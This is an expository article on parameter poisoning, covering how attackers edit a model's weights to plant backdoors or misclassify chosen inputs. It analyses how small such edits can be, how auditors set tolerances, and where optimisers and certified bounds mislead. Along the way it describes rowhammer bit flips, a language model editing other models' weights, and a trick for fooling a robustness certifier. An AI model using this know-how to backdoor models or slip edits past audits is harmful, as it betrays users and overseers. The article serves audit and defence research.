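# Parameter poisoning with small weight changes: what one sample bounds and what many samples cost

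## Parameter poisoning and how the size of a weight change is measured

In parameter poisoning, an attacker edits the weights of a trained machine-learning model, which are the numbers inside it, so that the model gives wrong outputs on some inputs and behaves normally on the others. The attacker does not change the training data or the program code. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model has billions. Successful attacks have changed as few as one weight and as many as nearly all of them.

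The size of the weight change needed to poison a model matters most to whoever checks the model for tampering. The checker often cannot require an exact match with a reference copy, because small numerical differences also arise without tampering, so the checker has to decide how much difference to allow.

### From weights to an output

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix, adds a second list of numbers (the biases), and usually replaces any negative results with zero. In the notation of Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, the first layer of a plain classifier computes

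x₁ = ReLU(W₁x₀ + b₁),

where x₀ is the input, W₁ the matrix, b₁ the biases, and ReLU the step that sets negatives to zero. The last layer leaves that step out. Strictly, the weights are the entries of the matrices, but work on these attacks commonly lumps the biases in with them, and the symbol θ stands for the whole collection written out as one long list. After an attack the list reads θ + Δθ. The difference Δθ is the weight perturbation.

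The last layer of a classifier produces a score, called a logit, for each possible class, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest logit. (Many models also turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps their order.) The margin on an input is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets 5.0 for cat, 4.2 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The margin is 0.8. If an edit to the weights lowers cat to 4.5 and raises dog to 4.6, the margin becomes −0.1 and the model outputs "dog". Making the model output "fox" requires a larger change in the logits, because fox must overtake both cat and dog.

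A language model works the same way with a much longer list of classes. It assigns a logit to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, outputs one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers often reduce this to a classification task because the results are easier to measure. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ended each prompt with a customer or film review and the word "Sentiment:", then compared only the scores of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. The margin is a less reliable guide to the output when the model generates text freely, because many systems draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a slightly negative margin can still be chosen. A longer answer also has a separate margin for each token, so an answer of forty tokens has forty margins.

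### Editing weights, training data or inputs

*Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) classifies attacks on neural networks by what the attacker changes. Evasion alters the input when the model is used, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph. Data poisoning corrupts the training set, which damages the model during training. Parameter poisoning, which the paper calls fault injection, changes the weights themselves. The US standards institute makes similar distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025), which uses "model poisoning" where the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Usage is not settled, though. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) applies the same phrase to hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training.

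Parameter poisoning can look like data poisoning, because an attacker may use poisoned data to work out the edit. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack. It still counts as parameter poisoning because the attacker trains a private copy of the model, replaces the original weights with the new ones, and does not change the data the victim's model learned from.

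Poisoning a model by fine-tuning (further training) can change far more of its weights than editing them directly. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) used both methods to plant the same hidden behaviour in a language model with 494 million weights. Fine-tuning on poisoned data changed 99.84% of the weights, while a direct edit changed 0.02%. Both versions gave the attacker's answer on every test article that contained the trigger. These percentages don't measure how much each weight changed.

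Changing a weight can affect every input the model sees, which Zhao and colleagues call the global effect. Evasion avoids this problem for the attacker because altering one photograph affects only that photograph. In the cat example, adding 0.81 to the final bias for "dog" is enough to change the prediction to "dog", but it also does so for every other input where the score for "dog" is less than 0.81 below the top score.

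### Who could change the weights

A company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through a cloud service typically never sees the resulting weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the cloud provider as the adversary. The provider may be dishonest, or it may be an honest firm with an intruder or a malicious employee. The attacker controls all the software outside a small piece of protected hardware and can change any weight by any amount, either during fine-tuning or later, while the model is serving answers. The client's audit is the only safeguard, so small edits are useful to the attacker because they are harder to detect.

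Users of open models face a different risk, which is that whoever supplies the checkpoint, the file of saved weights, may have altered it. Garg and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public checkpoint, edits it, and then either posts it on a phishing site or breaks into the original host and replaces the file. Editing the weights no longer takes much skill. Liu and colleagues left this step entirely to an inexpensive language model, which inspected and rewrote the weights of other models at an average cost of $1.74 and 16.5 minutes per run.

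Attackers who cannot write to the file can instead cause faults in the memory that holds the weights while the model runs. They can do this with a laser or with rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses the same memory rows so rapidly that nearby bits flip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to plant a backdoor this way end to end on actual hardware. *GPUHammer* (2025) brought rowhammer to the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, producing eight bit flips in all. According to SecurityWeek, one flip was enough to cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which any user would notice. A stealthy edit is harder because the attacker cannot pick bits freely. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of memory cells that rowhammer can flip, in places that differ from one device to the next. NVIDIA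 recommends error-correcting memory as the defence, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on processors that have it, designed to produce orders of magnitude more flips than earlier attacks.

### Chosen samples and backdoors

An attacker with access to the weights may have either of two goals. In a chosen-sample attack, the goal is to make the edited model give the wrong answer on specific, unmodified inputs, such as one person's photograph or a file that a malware detector should stop. The attacker has a finite list of these inputs and succeeds if the model gets every one wrong.

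A backdoor works through a trigger that the attacker can add to any input. Wang and colleagues added a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels to the corner of an image of a handwritten digit, which made the edited model classify any digit as 0. Garg and colleagues define the aim in terms of the original model M, the edited model M′ and the trigger T. For an ordinary input x, M′(x) should equal M(x), while M′(x + T) should equal the attacker's chosen answer. This has to hold for inputs the attacker has never seen, whereas a chosen-sample attack only has to work on a specific list of inputs.

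The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that give the attacker's output. For backdoors, Wang and colleagues compute it only over triggered inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target, since the others would count as successes even without an attack. The rate means little on its own, because a model that answers "airplane" to everything scores 100% when airplane is the target. One edit they tested had a milder form of this problem. It reached 100% on triggered images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.96% to 69.47%, and the model labelled 24.41% of untriggered images of other classes as airplanes.

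The edit must therefore also preserve clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs. This requirement has a loose form and a strict one. The loose form requires only that overall accuracy stay about the same, so new errors can be offset by corrected ones. In one set of runs by Liu and colleagues, clean accuracy changed by only 0.09 percentage points, but an average of 46.5 predictions flipped in each test set of about 4,000 reviews. Garg and colleagues' condition, M′(x) = M(x), is the strict form and would rule out those flips.

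Researchers have largely set harder goals for parameter poisoning over time, beginning with the fault injection attack of 2017, which *SNIFF* (2020) calls the seminal work. That attack made a network misclassify a single input, either by changing one bias or by using gradients (the slopes that show how the output responds to each weight) to find a set of small changes. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues extended it to several images at once and required that other images keep their labels. In 2020 Garg and colleagues took the idea of a barely visible change to an input, applied it to weights, and used it to plant backdoors in trained classifiers. Attacks on language models developed in parallel. Early ones wrote the backdoor into the pretrained weights because later fine-tuning easily overwrites one planted through data, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026)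 recounts. BadEdit (2024) then adapted a method for editing single facts and needed only about 15 samples. By November 2026, Wang and colleagues had tested whether five language models could edit the weights themselves, without running the target model or seeing task data. All five succeeded on a small digit classifier, and one, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three targets.

### Measuring the edit

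"Small" has several meanings in this literature, and an edit can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, in a model with a million weights, each of size 0.02, one edit might add 0.001 to every weight, while another might add 1 to a single weight.

| Measure | Definition | 0.001 added to each of a million weights | 1 added to a single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of weights changed | 1,000,000 | 1 |
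| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest single change | 0.001 | 1 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 1 |
| Relative L2 | L2 of the change divided by L2 of the original weights | 5% | 5% |

Both changes have an L2 norm of 1, because 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1 and 1² = 1. The original weights have an L2 norm of 0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20, so each change is 5% of the original norm.

Two edits with the same L2 norm can have very different effects. If all million weights feed one logit and every incoming value is 1, the first edit raises that logit by 1,000 and the second raises it by 1. Real incoming values have mixed signs, but an attacker who knows them can give each small change the same sign as the value it multiplies. For a given L2 norm, an edit moves a logit most when it consists of many tiny changes that all push the logit in the same direction.

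The effort a weight change takes depends on the attacker. Someone flipping bits in memory needs more effort for each extra bit, so the number of changed weights matters and the size of each change hardly does. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311. That edit has an L0 of 1 and, in the model above, a relative L2 of more than 6,500%. Garg and colleagues limited L∞, partly because rounding error is also bounded for each weight. Relative L2 is the natural choice for an audit that compares whole blocks of weights, and Jin and colleagues use it to measure both attacks and honest error.

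Converting between the measures gives only bounds. The L2 norm is at least L∞ and at most L∞ × √L0. A rule that no weight may move by more than 0.01 therefore caps L2 at 10 in a model with a million weights and at about 894 in one with eight billion.

The size of a relative change also depends on which weights are in the denominator. Liu and colleagues report one edit that changed 22.47 million entries of one matrix and shifted it by 0.54%, and another that changed 6,144 entries in total and shifted one of the matrices involved by 8.58%. Each percentage is relative to a single matrix. If a model consisted of a hundred matrices with equal norms, the norm of the whole model would be ten times that of each matrix, so an 8.58% change to one matrix would be a 0.86% change to the model.

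### Why the required size matters

An auditor who has a trusted reference copy of a model can detect a change of even one bit by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, so the size of the change doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend signed records and file digests for published checkpoints. A freshly fine-tuned model has no such reference, so an auditor has to repeat part of the training and compare the results. The same calculation gives slightly different numbers on different hardware because processors round off and add numbers in different orders. The recomputation error is the resulting difference between honest runs, and the tolerance is the largest difference that the auditor accepts as honest.

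Suppose the recomputation error never exceeds 0.01% in relative L2 and the smallest harmful edit is 1%. Any tolerance between the two would detect every harmful edit without flagging an honest provider. If the smallest harmful edit were 0.005%, no tolerance could do both. Jin and colleagues compared recomputation error with harmful edit size in this way, using attacks each optimised on a single sample.

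The auditor's side of the comparison is fairly easy to measure by repeating the computation and checking the result. The attacker's side is harder because the auditor needs to know the smallest edit that works, and experiments include only edits that somebody happened to find. A successful attack at 1% proves that 1% is enough, but a better attacker might need only a hundredth of that.

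## Stating the attack as a smallest-change problem, and what one sample can bound

To stay inside an audit's tolerance, an attacker has to find a small weight change that still produces the wrong outputs. Jin and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem, with one version for backdoors and another for chosen samples. In both, the attacker may change every weight at once.

### The two problems

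For a backdoor, the attacker has to

minimise ‖Δθ‖₂ subject to

(1) f(x; θ + Δθ) = t for every triggered input x, and

(2) loss(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ 0 for every clean input x.

Here ‖Δθ‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weight perturbation, f(x; θ + Δθ) is the edited model's output on the input x, and t is the attacker's target answer. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the correct answer with full confidence.

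For chosen samples, let T be the attacker's list and yᵢ the wrong answer that the attacker wants on sample i. The problem is then to

minimise ‖Δθ‖₂ subject to f(xᵢ; θ + Δθ) = yᵢ for every sample i in T.

This version has no condition on clean inputs. If the attacker wants "dog" for every photograph on the list, an edit that makes the model answer "dog" to everything is a valid solution. A lower bound on the size of the edit still holds for an attacker who must also preserve clean accuracy, because that attacker has fewer edits to choose from and cannot find a smaller one. However, the smallest edit in this version may be smaller than a stealthy attack requires.

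The backdoor version does require the loss on clean inputs to be "approximately zero", but this condition needs a numerical threshold to be usable. Few trained models have a loss near zero on all ordinary inputs. A language model usually can't predict the next word of a news article with certainty, so its loss is well above zero even without tampering. The attacker would have to improve the model to meet the condition literally. A workable version would cap the rise in loss over the original model's, or the number of clean predictions that may change, and the smallest edit will depend on the cap.

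Jin and colleagues searched for solutions with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. The steps made the wrong answer more likely, while a penalty on the L2 norm limited the total change. They ran each attack on a single sample "to establish the lower bound on required perturbations", and noted that real attacks usually have to compromise several samples and so need larger changes. This reasoning holds for the smallest possible changes, but it can fail for the changes an optimiser finds, which may not be the smallest.

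### Why extra samples cannot lower the true minimum

Let F(T) be the set of all weight changes that give the attacker's answers on every sample in T, and let m(T) be the smallest norm in that set. Suppose T′ is T with more samples added. Any weight change that works for all of T′ also works for all of T, so F(T′) is a subset of F(T). The smallest norm in a set can't be larger than the smallest norm in its subset, so m(T) ≤ m(T′).

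A list with one sample on it is the shortest possible. The multi-sample minimum is therefore at least as large as the single-sample minimum of each sample on the list, including the largest:

m(T) ≥ the largest m({i}) among the samples i in T.

This proof uses no properties specific to neural networks, so it holds for any architecture. It also holds for any norm. It covers backdoors too, because each triggered input and each clean input adds another condition.

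An attack on several samples needs a change at least as large as the largest of their single-sample minima. Suppose three photographs have minima of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An edit that flips all three has a norm of at least 0.9. A norm of 0.9 is enough if the smallest edit that flips the third photograph also flips the other two. The norm may need to be larger if the three edits interfere with one another.

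Many published attacks succeed on only part of their list, which lowers the bound. An attacker who needs any two of the three photographs must change the weights by at least 0.5, because every pair contains a photograph that requires a change of at least 0.5. In general, an attack that must succeed on any k samples from a list requires a change at least as large as the kth smallest single-sample minimum.

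With k = 1, that is the minimum for the easiest sample, here 0.2. An auditor who wants to rule out every attack has to use this figure, since the attacker may care only about that photograph. The average of the three minimums is 0.53, and a tolerance of 0.4 based on that average would allow an edit that flips the first photograph.

The easiest sample to flip may need only a tiny weight change. If the last layer has biases, the bias edit from the earlier cat example works on any input, so an input with a margin of 0.001 can be flipped by an edit with an L2 norm of about 0.001. Such inputs always exist when inputs can vary smoothly. For example, as a photograph of a cat gradually morphs into one of a dog, the margin passes through zero. No positive tolerance can therefore exclude attacks on every input, and the auditor has to specify which inputs the bound covers. Single-sample minima for 100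 test images give a lower bound on the size of attacks on those images, but a smaller change may flip an image outside the test set.

### What an optimiser finds

A successful edit shows only that its own size is enough, so the found perturbation for one sample is at or above the single-sample minimum. So is the multi-sample minimum, and knowing that two numbers both exceed a third does not tell us which of the two is larger. The full order is

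certified lower bound ≤ single-sample minimum ≤ multi-sample minimum ≤ found multi-sample perturbation,

and, separately,

single-sample minimum ≤ found single-sample perturbation.

Suppose the smallest weight change that flips one sample is 0.2% in relative L2, but the optimiser finds only a 0.9% change. Suppose also that the smallest change that flips all ten samples on a list is 0.5%. An auditor who treats 0.9% as the minimum for one sample and sets the tolerance at 0.8% will accept the 0.5% edit that flips all ten.

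An optimiser can miss the minimum in two ways. It may overshoot in a good direction if the penalty on the norm is weak, because the steps continue well after the prediction has flipped. This is easy to fix by shrinking the finished edit until the wrong answer only just scores highest. The optimiser may also settle on a poor direction, which shrinking does not fix. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, observed overshoot on a small network for which they could calculate the exact minimum.

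The overshoot can be large. Zhao and colleagues tried to flip the classification of one handwritten digit by changing as few last-layer parameters as possible, with no constraint on how other images were classified. Their method changed 222 of the 2,010 parameters, but only two when they restricted it to the biases. Changing the bias of the wanted class is always enough, and the first search could have made that edit too, so it changed 222 times as many parameters as necessary. A search that minimises the L2 norm instead of the number of changed parameters may do better, since the L2 norm varies smoothly and is easier to minimise.

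The L2 results in the same paper have a related problem. Flipping the labels of five images while keeping those of five others took an edit with an L2 norm of 344, but flipping five while keeping fifteen took only 226. If the twenty images in the second attack included the ten in the first, the second edit also solves the first problem, and the first edit was at least 52% larger than necessary. Zhao and colleagues also found that fewer parameters changed when they protected more images. They reasoned that the attack needs fewer modifications because keeping more labels makes the edited model resemble the original. But the true minimum cannot fall as more images are protected, because an edit that protects 1,000 images also protects any 200 of them. More likely, the extra images led the optimiser to smaller edits that were already available.

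Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found the same effect without an attacker in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. They were rounding a network's weights to a few bits each while trying to keep it accurate. Limiting how far each weight could move improved accuracy even on the training data, although an extra limit cannot improve the best achievable result. Their explanation is that the problem is non-convex, meaning it has many local optima where a search can get stuck, and that the limit led the search to a better one.

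There is no known efficient way to check in general whether an optimiser has reached the true minimum. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied the closely related problem of deciding whether any change within a given limit on each weight can push the network's output into a forbidden region. Wurm proved that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The difficulty arises because the weights are unknowns that multiply other unknowns, whereas in an ordinary robustness check they are known constants. The problem stays this hard for a single fixed input, for networks without ReLU, and for limits that shrink as the network grows. However, this is a worst-case result, and its proof relies on networks that use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do. Particular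 cases can be easy. For example, Evans and Tanner have an exact formula for changes to a single layer, provided that the later layers are invertible near the values in question.

### Floors that do not depend on a search

A certified lower bound is proved from the model, so it doesn't depend on how well an optimiser performs. Evans and Tanner derive one from the margin and a cap on how fast the logits can change with the weights. If the margin is large and the logits change slowly, no small edit can eliminate the margin. The bound is guaranteed only if the cap holds. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they estimated the cap from the slope at the tested weights. The slope may be steeper a short distance away, so the resulting threshold is an estimate rather than a certified bound.

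Certified bounds are often far too low to be useful. Weng and colleagues compared theirs with actual attacks on a ten-layer digit classifier, using the largest change to any one weight as the measure. For the last layer, the certified bound was 0.0083 and the attack used 0.073, about nine times as much. For the seventh layer, the figures were 0.000002 and 0.042, a ratio of 21,000. The proof assumes the worst case at each layer the change passes through, and these assumptions compound. The attack also had to change the classification of a whole set of images while preserving that of others, so part of the gap may come from the larger weight change this requires, though the comparison doesn't show how much.

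*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) also bounds how far the margin can move when one layer changes. Evans and Tanner consider that bound far less precise than their exact formula because it also assumes the worst case at every layer.

The weight change an optimiser finds for one sample can give a lower bound if someone can show how far the optimiser overshoots the true minimum. If it never overshoots more than fivefold on the samples in question, a found change of 1% means the single-sample and multi-sample minima are both at least 0.2%. Testing the optimiser on small networks with known minima gives some idea of the overshoot, but the overshoot may be different on a model with billions of weights.

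### What else moves the minimum

Letting the attacker change more layers can never raise the true minimum. Evans and Tanner prove this with the same kind of argument as the one for samples. An edit to the last layer is also an edit to the whole model, with zero change everywhere else, so the unrestricted attacker can make every edit the restricted one can. They also tested this by retraining a ten-layer network to change the label of one training point, and the weight change they found shrank as they unfroze more layers. A minimum calculated for one layer is therefore not a lower bound for an attacker who can write to the whole file, and Jin and colleagues were right to let every weight change. If the changes are measured as relative sizes, the comparison holds only when both are divided by the same quantity.

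The choice of wrong label has a similar effect. Jin and colleagues' chosen-sample problem fixes yᵢ in advance. An attacker who only wants the cat photograph to be classified as anything but "cat" can try every wrong class and pick the one that needs the smallest weight change, so the minimum with a free label is at most the minimum with a fixed one. An experiment that assigns wrong labels at random may therefore report a much larger change than misclassification alone needs. The runner-up class is a sensible first guess, but it does not always need the smallest change, because a deep network's logits respond to weight changes at different rates.

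A backdoor problem also specifies the trigger. An attacker who can choose the trigger along with the weights never needs a larger weight change than one who is given the trigger. Some patterns already fool an unedited model on most inputs, and making one of these a reliable trigger may take very little editing.

Clean conditions raise the minimum weight change, and stricter ones can raise it further. Zhao and colleagues require other images to keep their labels, whereas Evans and Tanner's exact formula requires the logits on other samples to stay exactly the same and the attacked samples to reach logits specified in advance. An edit that preserves the logits also preserves the labels, so the stricter condition requires at least as large a change. The number of protected images also matters. When Zhao and colleagues flipped one digit and protected 49 other images, accuracy on the 10,000 test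 images fell from 99.5% to 85.2%. With 999 protected images, it fell only to 98.7%. An edit that protects only a few images is therefore weak evidence of how large a stealthy attack must be, though it is still useful evidence about the minimum without a clean condition.

An attack that minimises one norm can be far from the minimum in another. Zhao and colleagues changed the classification of one image while preserving those of nine others, using one attack that minimised the number of changed parameters and another that minimised the L2 norm of the change. The first changed 1,026 parameters with an L2 norm of 863, and the second changed 1,431 with an L2 norm of 393. L2 norms taken from attacks built to change few parameters will therefore overestimate the L2 change that an attacker needs.

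A reported attack size is hard to use without these details. A careful statement might read: "We attacked each of 1,000 test images separately, with every weight free to change, any wrong label accepted and no clean condition. The smallest successful edit we found, over 20 restarts per image, was 0.3% of the model's L2 norm. We can prove that no edit below 0.001% flips any of these images." The 0.3% would be an upper bound on the edit size needed to flip the easiest image. Only the 0.001% would be a lower bound for every attack on the set.

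## Calculating the smallest change that flips one sample

If an attacker can edit only the last layer, an auditor can calculate the smallest successful edit exactly from two numbers. An exact formula also exists for edits to earlier layers, but only under conditions that many networks do not meet. For edits to every layer at once, there is only a lower bound.

### The last layer

Let z be the list of numbers that enters the last layer, usually called the features, and let ‖z‖ be its L2 norm. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and a class's logit is the sum of the products of its row with z. (Biases can wait a moment.) If the correct class is cat and the runner-up is dog, the margin is

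m = (w_cat − w_dog) · z.

Suppose an edit adds a list a to the cat row and a list b to the dog row. The two logits tie when (b − a) · z = m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which caps a product of this kind by the lengths of the two lists,

m = (b − a) · z ≤ ‖b − a‖ ‖z‖ ≤ √2 · √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) · ‖z‖.

The square root of ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² is the L2 norm of the whole edit, so

‖ΔW‖ ≥ m / (√2 ‖z‖).

Subtracting (m / 2‖z‖²) z from the cat row and adding it to the dog row reaches this limit exactly. Every row of the resulting ΔW is a multiple of z, so ΔW has rank one.

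With a margin of 4 and features of length 10, each of the two rows changes by 0.2, so the whole edit has norm √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. This produces a tie, and a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label. Changing only one of the two rows would require a norm of 0.4. Changing only the biases would require 2.83, ten times as much as changing the weights, because the features multiply the effect of a weight change by 10 but don't multiply the effect of a bias change. Letting the attacker change biases as well as weights lowers the minimum only from 0.283 to 0.281.

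In the last layer, the runner-up is always the wrong class that requires the smallest edit, because it has the smallest gap and the factor √2‖z‖ is the same for every class.

The absolute figure of 0.28 depends on the relative scale of the network's layers. In a ReLU network, halving the weights and biases of the second-to-last layer and doubling the weights of the last layer leaves every output unchanged. This halves the length of the features, so the smallest last-layer change that flips the sample doubles to 0.57. The norm of the last weight matrix also doubles, so the minimum relative to that norm stays the same, though the minimum relative to the norm of the whole model usually changes.

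### Earlier layers

An edit to an earlier layer passes through the later layers before it reaches the logits. Evans and Tanner deal with this by working backwards. For one sample, the steps are:

1. Choose target logits that put the wrong class on top.
2. Find an output of the edited layer that the later layers would turn into those logits. Let u be the difference between that output and the current one.
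3. Find the smallest matrix ΔW that changes the layer's output by u. If z now stands for the edited layer's input, the answer is ΔW = u zᵀ / ‖z‖², whose norm is ‖u‖ / ‖z‖.

No smaller matrix can work in step 3, because a matrix of norm s changes the layer's output by at most s‖z‖. The same formula covers several samples, with a matrix in place of z.

The last layer's output is already the logits, so step 2 is trivial. Lowering the cat logit by m/2 and raising the dog logit by m/2 makes the length of u m/√2, so the formula gives m / (√2‖z‖), as before.

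Step 2 requires the later layers to be locally invertible, meaning that near the current values, a layer's output can be recovered from the logits. ReLU can break this because it turns every negative number into zero, so the original number can't be recovered. If all the relevant values stay positive, ReLU leaves them unchanged and the formula still applies. Leaky ReLU is always invertible because it shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them. Pooling layers aren't invertible because they replace a patch of numbers with its average or maximum, which many different patches could share. Evans and Tanner handle pooling by choosing one patch that would give the right pooled value, which yields an upper bound on the minimum change.

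Width causes a similar problem. When a layer with 512 outputs feeds ten logits, many different output vectors usually produce the same logits. Any of them gives a working edit, but only the one nearest the layer's current output gives the smallest edit.

The formula can also overstate the weight change needed to flip a sample, because its "exact minimum" applies only to target logits fixed in advance. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the later layers multiply the first by 10 to get the cat logit and the second by 1 to get the dog logit. Cat leads by a margin of 4, and the layer's input has length 10. Lowering cat by 2 and raising dog by 2 requires changes of 0.2 and 2 in the layer's outputs, and the formula gives a weight change of 0.201. If the attacker instead lowers cat by 4 and leaves dog alone, only the first output has to change, by 0.4, and the weight change is 0.04, about a fifth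 as large.

### The five-layer test

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network with leaky ReLU that sorts points on a plane into four classes. They took one point and set target logits that put the runner-up barely ahead. They then calculated the smallest edit for each layer, and every edit flipped the label. Next, they trained each layer alone to give the wrong label, with a penalty on the size of the change, at three penalty strengths.

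| Layer edited | Calculated minimum | Found, weak penalty | Found, medium penalty | Found, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 (no flip) | 0.022 (no flip) |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 (no flip) | 0.074 (no flip) |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 (no flip) | 0.087 (no flip) |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 | 0.090 (no flip) |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 | 0.091 (no flip) |

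No successful edit was smaller than the calculated minimum. With the weak penalty, the successful edits were 1.3 to 3.9 times as large as the minimum. Much of the excess was overshoot. In layer 5, for example, the margin ended at −14.17, although any value below zero would have flipped the label. The medium penalty came within 7% of the minimum in layers 4 and 5, but it was too strong for the other three layers, where the search stopped before the label flipped. The strong penalty prevented every flip. A search like this at a single penalty strength can therefore greatly overestimate the minimum or wrongly suggest that the sample cannot be flipped.

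The search could end at any logits that ranked the wrong class first, so it could have found an edit smaller than the calculated minimum without contradicting the theorem. The layer 2 results suggest that a better search would have done so. An edit of 0.074 left a margin of 3.18, and an edit of 0.126 left 1.53. If the margin kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about 0.174, 12% below the calculated 0.198. This extrapolates from only two edits, but it is what one would expect if other target logits needed a smaller edit than the chosen ones.

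### A bound for changes in every layer

Evans and Tanner's certified lower bound needs no invertibility condition and applies even when the attacker can change all the weights. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which means that any weight change Δθ moves the logit vector by at most L‖Δθ‖.

To flip the label, some wrong class has to make up at least the margin m on the correct class. If the correct logit falls by p and the wrong one rises by q, then p + q ≥ m. The sum p + q is at most √2 · √(p² + q²), which is at most √2 times the distance that the whole list of logits moves. Therefore m ≤ √2 L‖Δθ‖, or

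‖Δθ‖ ≥ m / (√2 L).

For the last layer, L is ‖z‖, because a weight change of norm s moves the logits by at most s‖z‖. The bound becomes m / (√2‖z‖), which is the exact size of the smallest change that flips the sample.

In other layers the bound can be lower than the true minimum, because the change that moves the logits furthest may have little effect on the margin, for example if it raises all the logits together. In the two-output example above, L is 100 and the bound is 0.028, modestly below the true minimum of about 0.04. The fixed-target figure of 0.201 is much worse because it is above the true minimum and so isn't a valid lower bound.

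In Evans and Tanner's ten-layer retraining test, joint edits shrank as more layers were free to change. The test also measured edits to each layer alone. The network had no activation functions and sorted points into the same four classes. The first layer needed the largest edit and the second a far smaller one, after which the size rose gradually with depth before falling at the last layer. Every single-layer edit was larger than the bound, which rose and fell with the edit size. These edits may be larger than flipping the one point requires, because the retraining also included the other training points with their original labels.

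In the five-layer network, by contrast, the calculated minimum fell from layer 1 to layer 4. Neither the first layers nor the last are always the most sensitive, so an auditor has to measure each model.

A rough calculation shows how much an attacker can gain by spreading an edit over several layers. Suppose the margin responds in proportion to each small change, and the layers need d₁, d₂, … when edited alone. The smallest joint edit is then

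1 / √(1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + …).

With ten equally sensitive layers, the joint minimum is about a third of the single-layer minimum. If the five calculated minima in the table are the sizes needed for a flip, the joint minimum is about 0.062, or 40% less than the best single-layer minimum. Under the same assumption, the joint minimum is never less than the best single-layer minimum divided by the square root of the number of layers.

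### Why an estimated L gives no guarantee

L is hard to obtain for a deep network. Evans and Tanner estimated it for ResNet18 by power iteration, which starts from a random direction in weight space and repeatedly adjusts it toward the direction in which the logits respond most strongly. The estimate is the strength of the response in the final direction. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated L at 564, which gives a threshold of about 0.003.

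If the iteration stops before it finds the steepest direction, the estimate of L is slightly low. Evans and Tanner saw less than 0.2% variation between runs, but estimates that agree may still all be low. The larger risk is that the slope is steeper farther from the current weights, in which case the smallest change that flips the sample can be below the estimated threshold.

An example with two weights shows this. The correct class has a fixed logit of 9 and the wrong class has a logit of w₁ × w₂, with both weights equal to 1, so the margin is 8. The slope at these weights is √2, so the bound is 8 / (√2 × √2) = 4. But raising both weights to 3 makes the logits tie, and that edit has a norm of 2.83, which is below the bound. The bound fails because each weight multiplies the other, so the slope grows as the weights grow. The same thing happens in any network when the attacker can change more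 than one layer, so no finite L holds for all possible weights.

A real certificate needs a cap that holds throughout a region. If an auditor can prove that L is valid for every edit smaller than some radius r, then no edit smaller than both r and m / (√2 L) can flip the label. In the two-weight example, the slope within a radius r is at most √2 + r. The best choice of r is about 1.77, which guarantees that no edit smaller than 1.77 can flip the label. This guarantee is correct, though well below the true minimum of 2.83.

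Certificates against altered inputs, which have used this approach for longer, have had the same problem. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that power iteration doesn't guarantee a valid cap. They also found ordinary bugs in an existing certifier. They exploited one by repeatedly halving the weights of a digit classifier's second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. This barely changed the classifier's behaviour but made the certifier compute a tiny L. The certifier then passed 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and safe from a certain amount of tampering, but Tobler and colleagues successfully attacked 8,682 of those it passed. Their replacement multiplies together a proven upper limit for each layer, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness.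 An auditor who computes L on weights from an untrusted provider should expect the provider to try something similar.

### Certified bounds from older and newer methods

Earlier work on certificates for weight changes mostly limited L∞, the largest change to any single weight. Weng and colleagues let every weight in one layer move by up to ε and calculated the range of values each later neuron could take. Where a neuron's range includes both positive and negative numbers, they bounded ReLU with two parallel lines, one above its graph and one below, so that they could carry upper and lower limits through to the logits. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no edit of that size can flip the label. They repeated the calculation with different values of ε to find the largest one that passes. For edits to several layers, they used plain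 ranges, which give looser limits.

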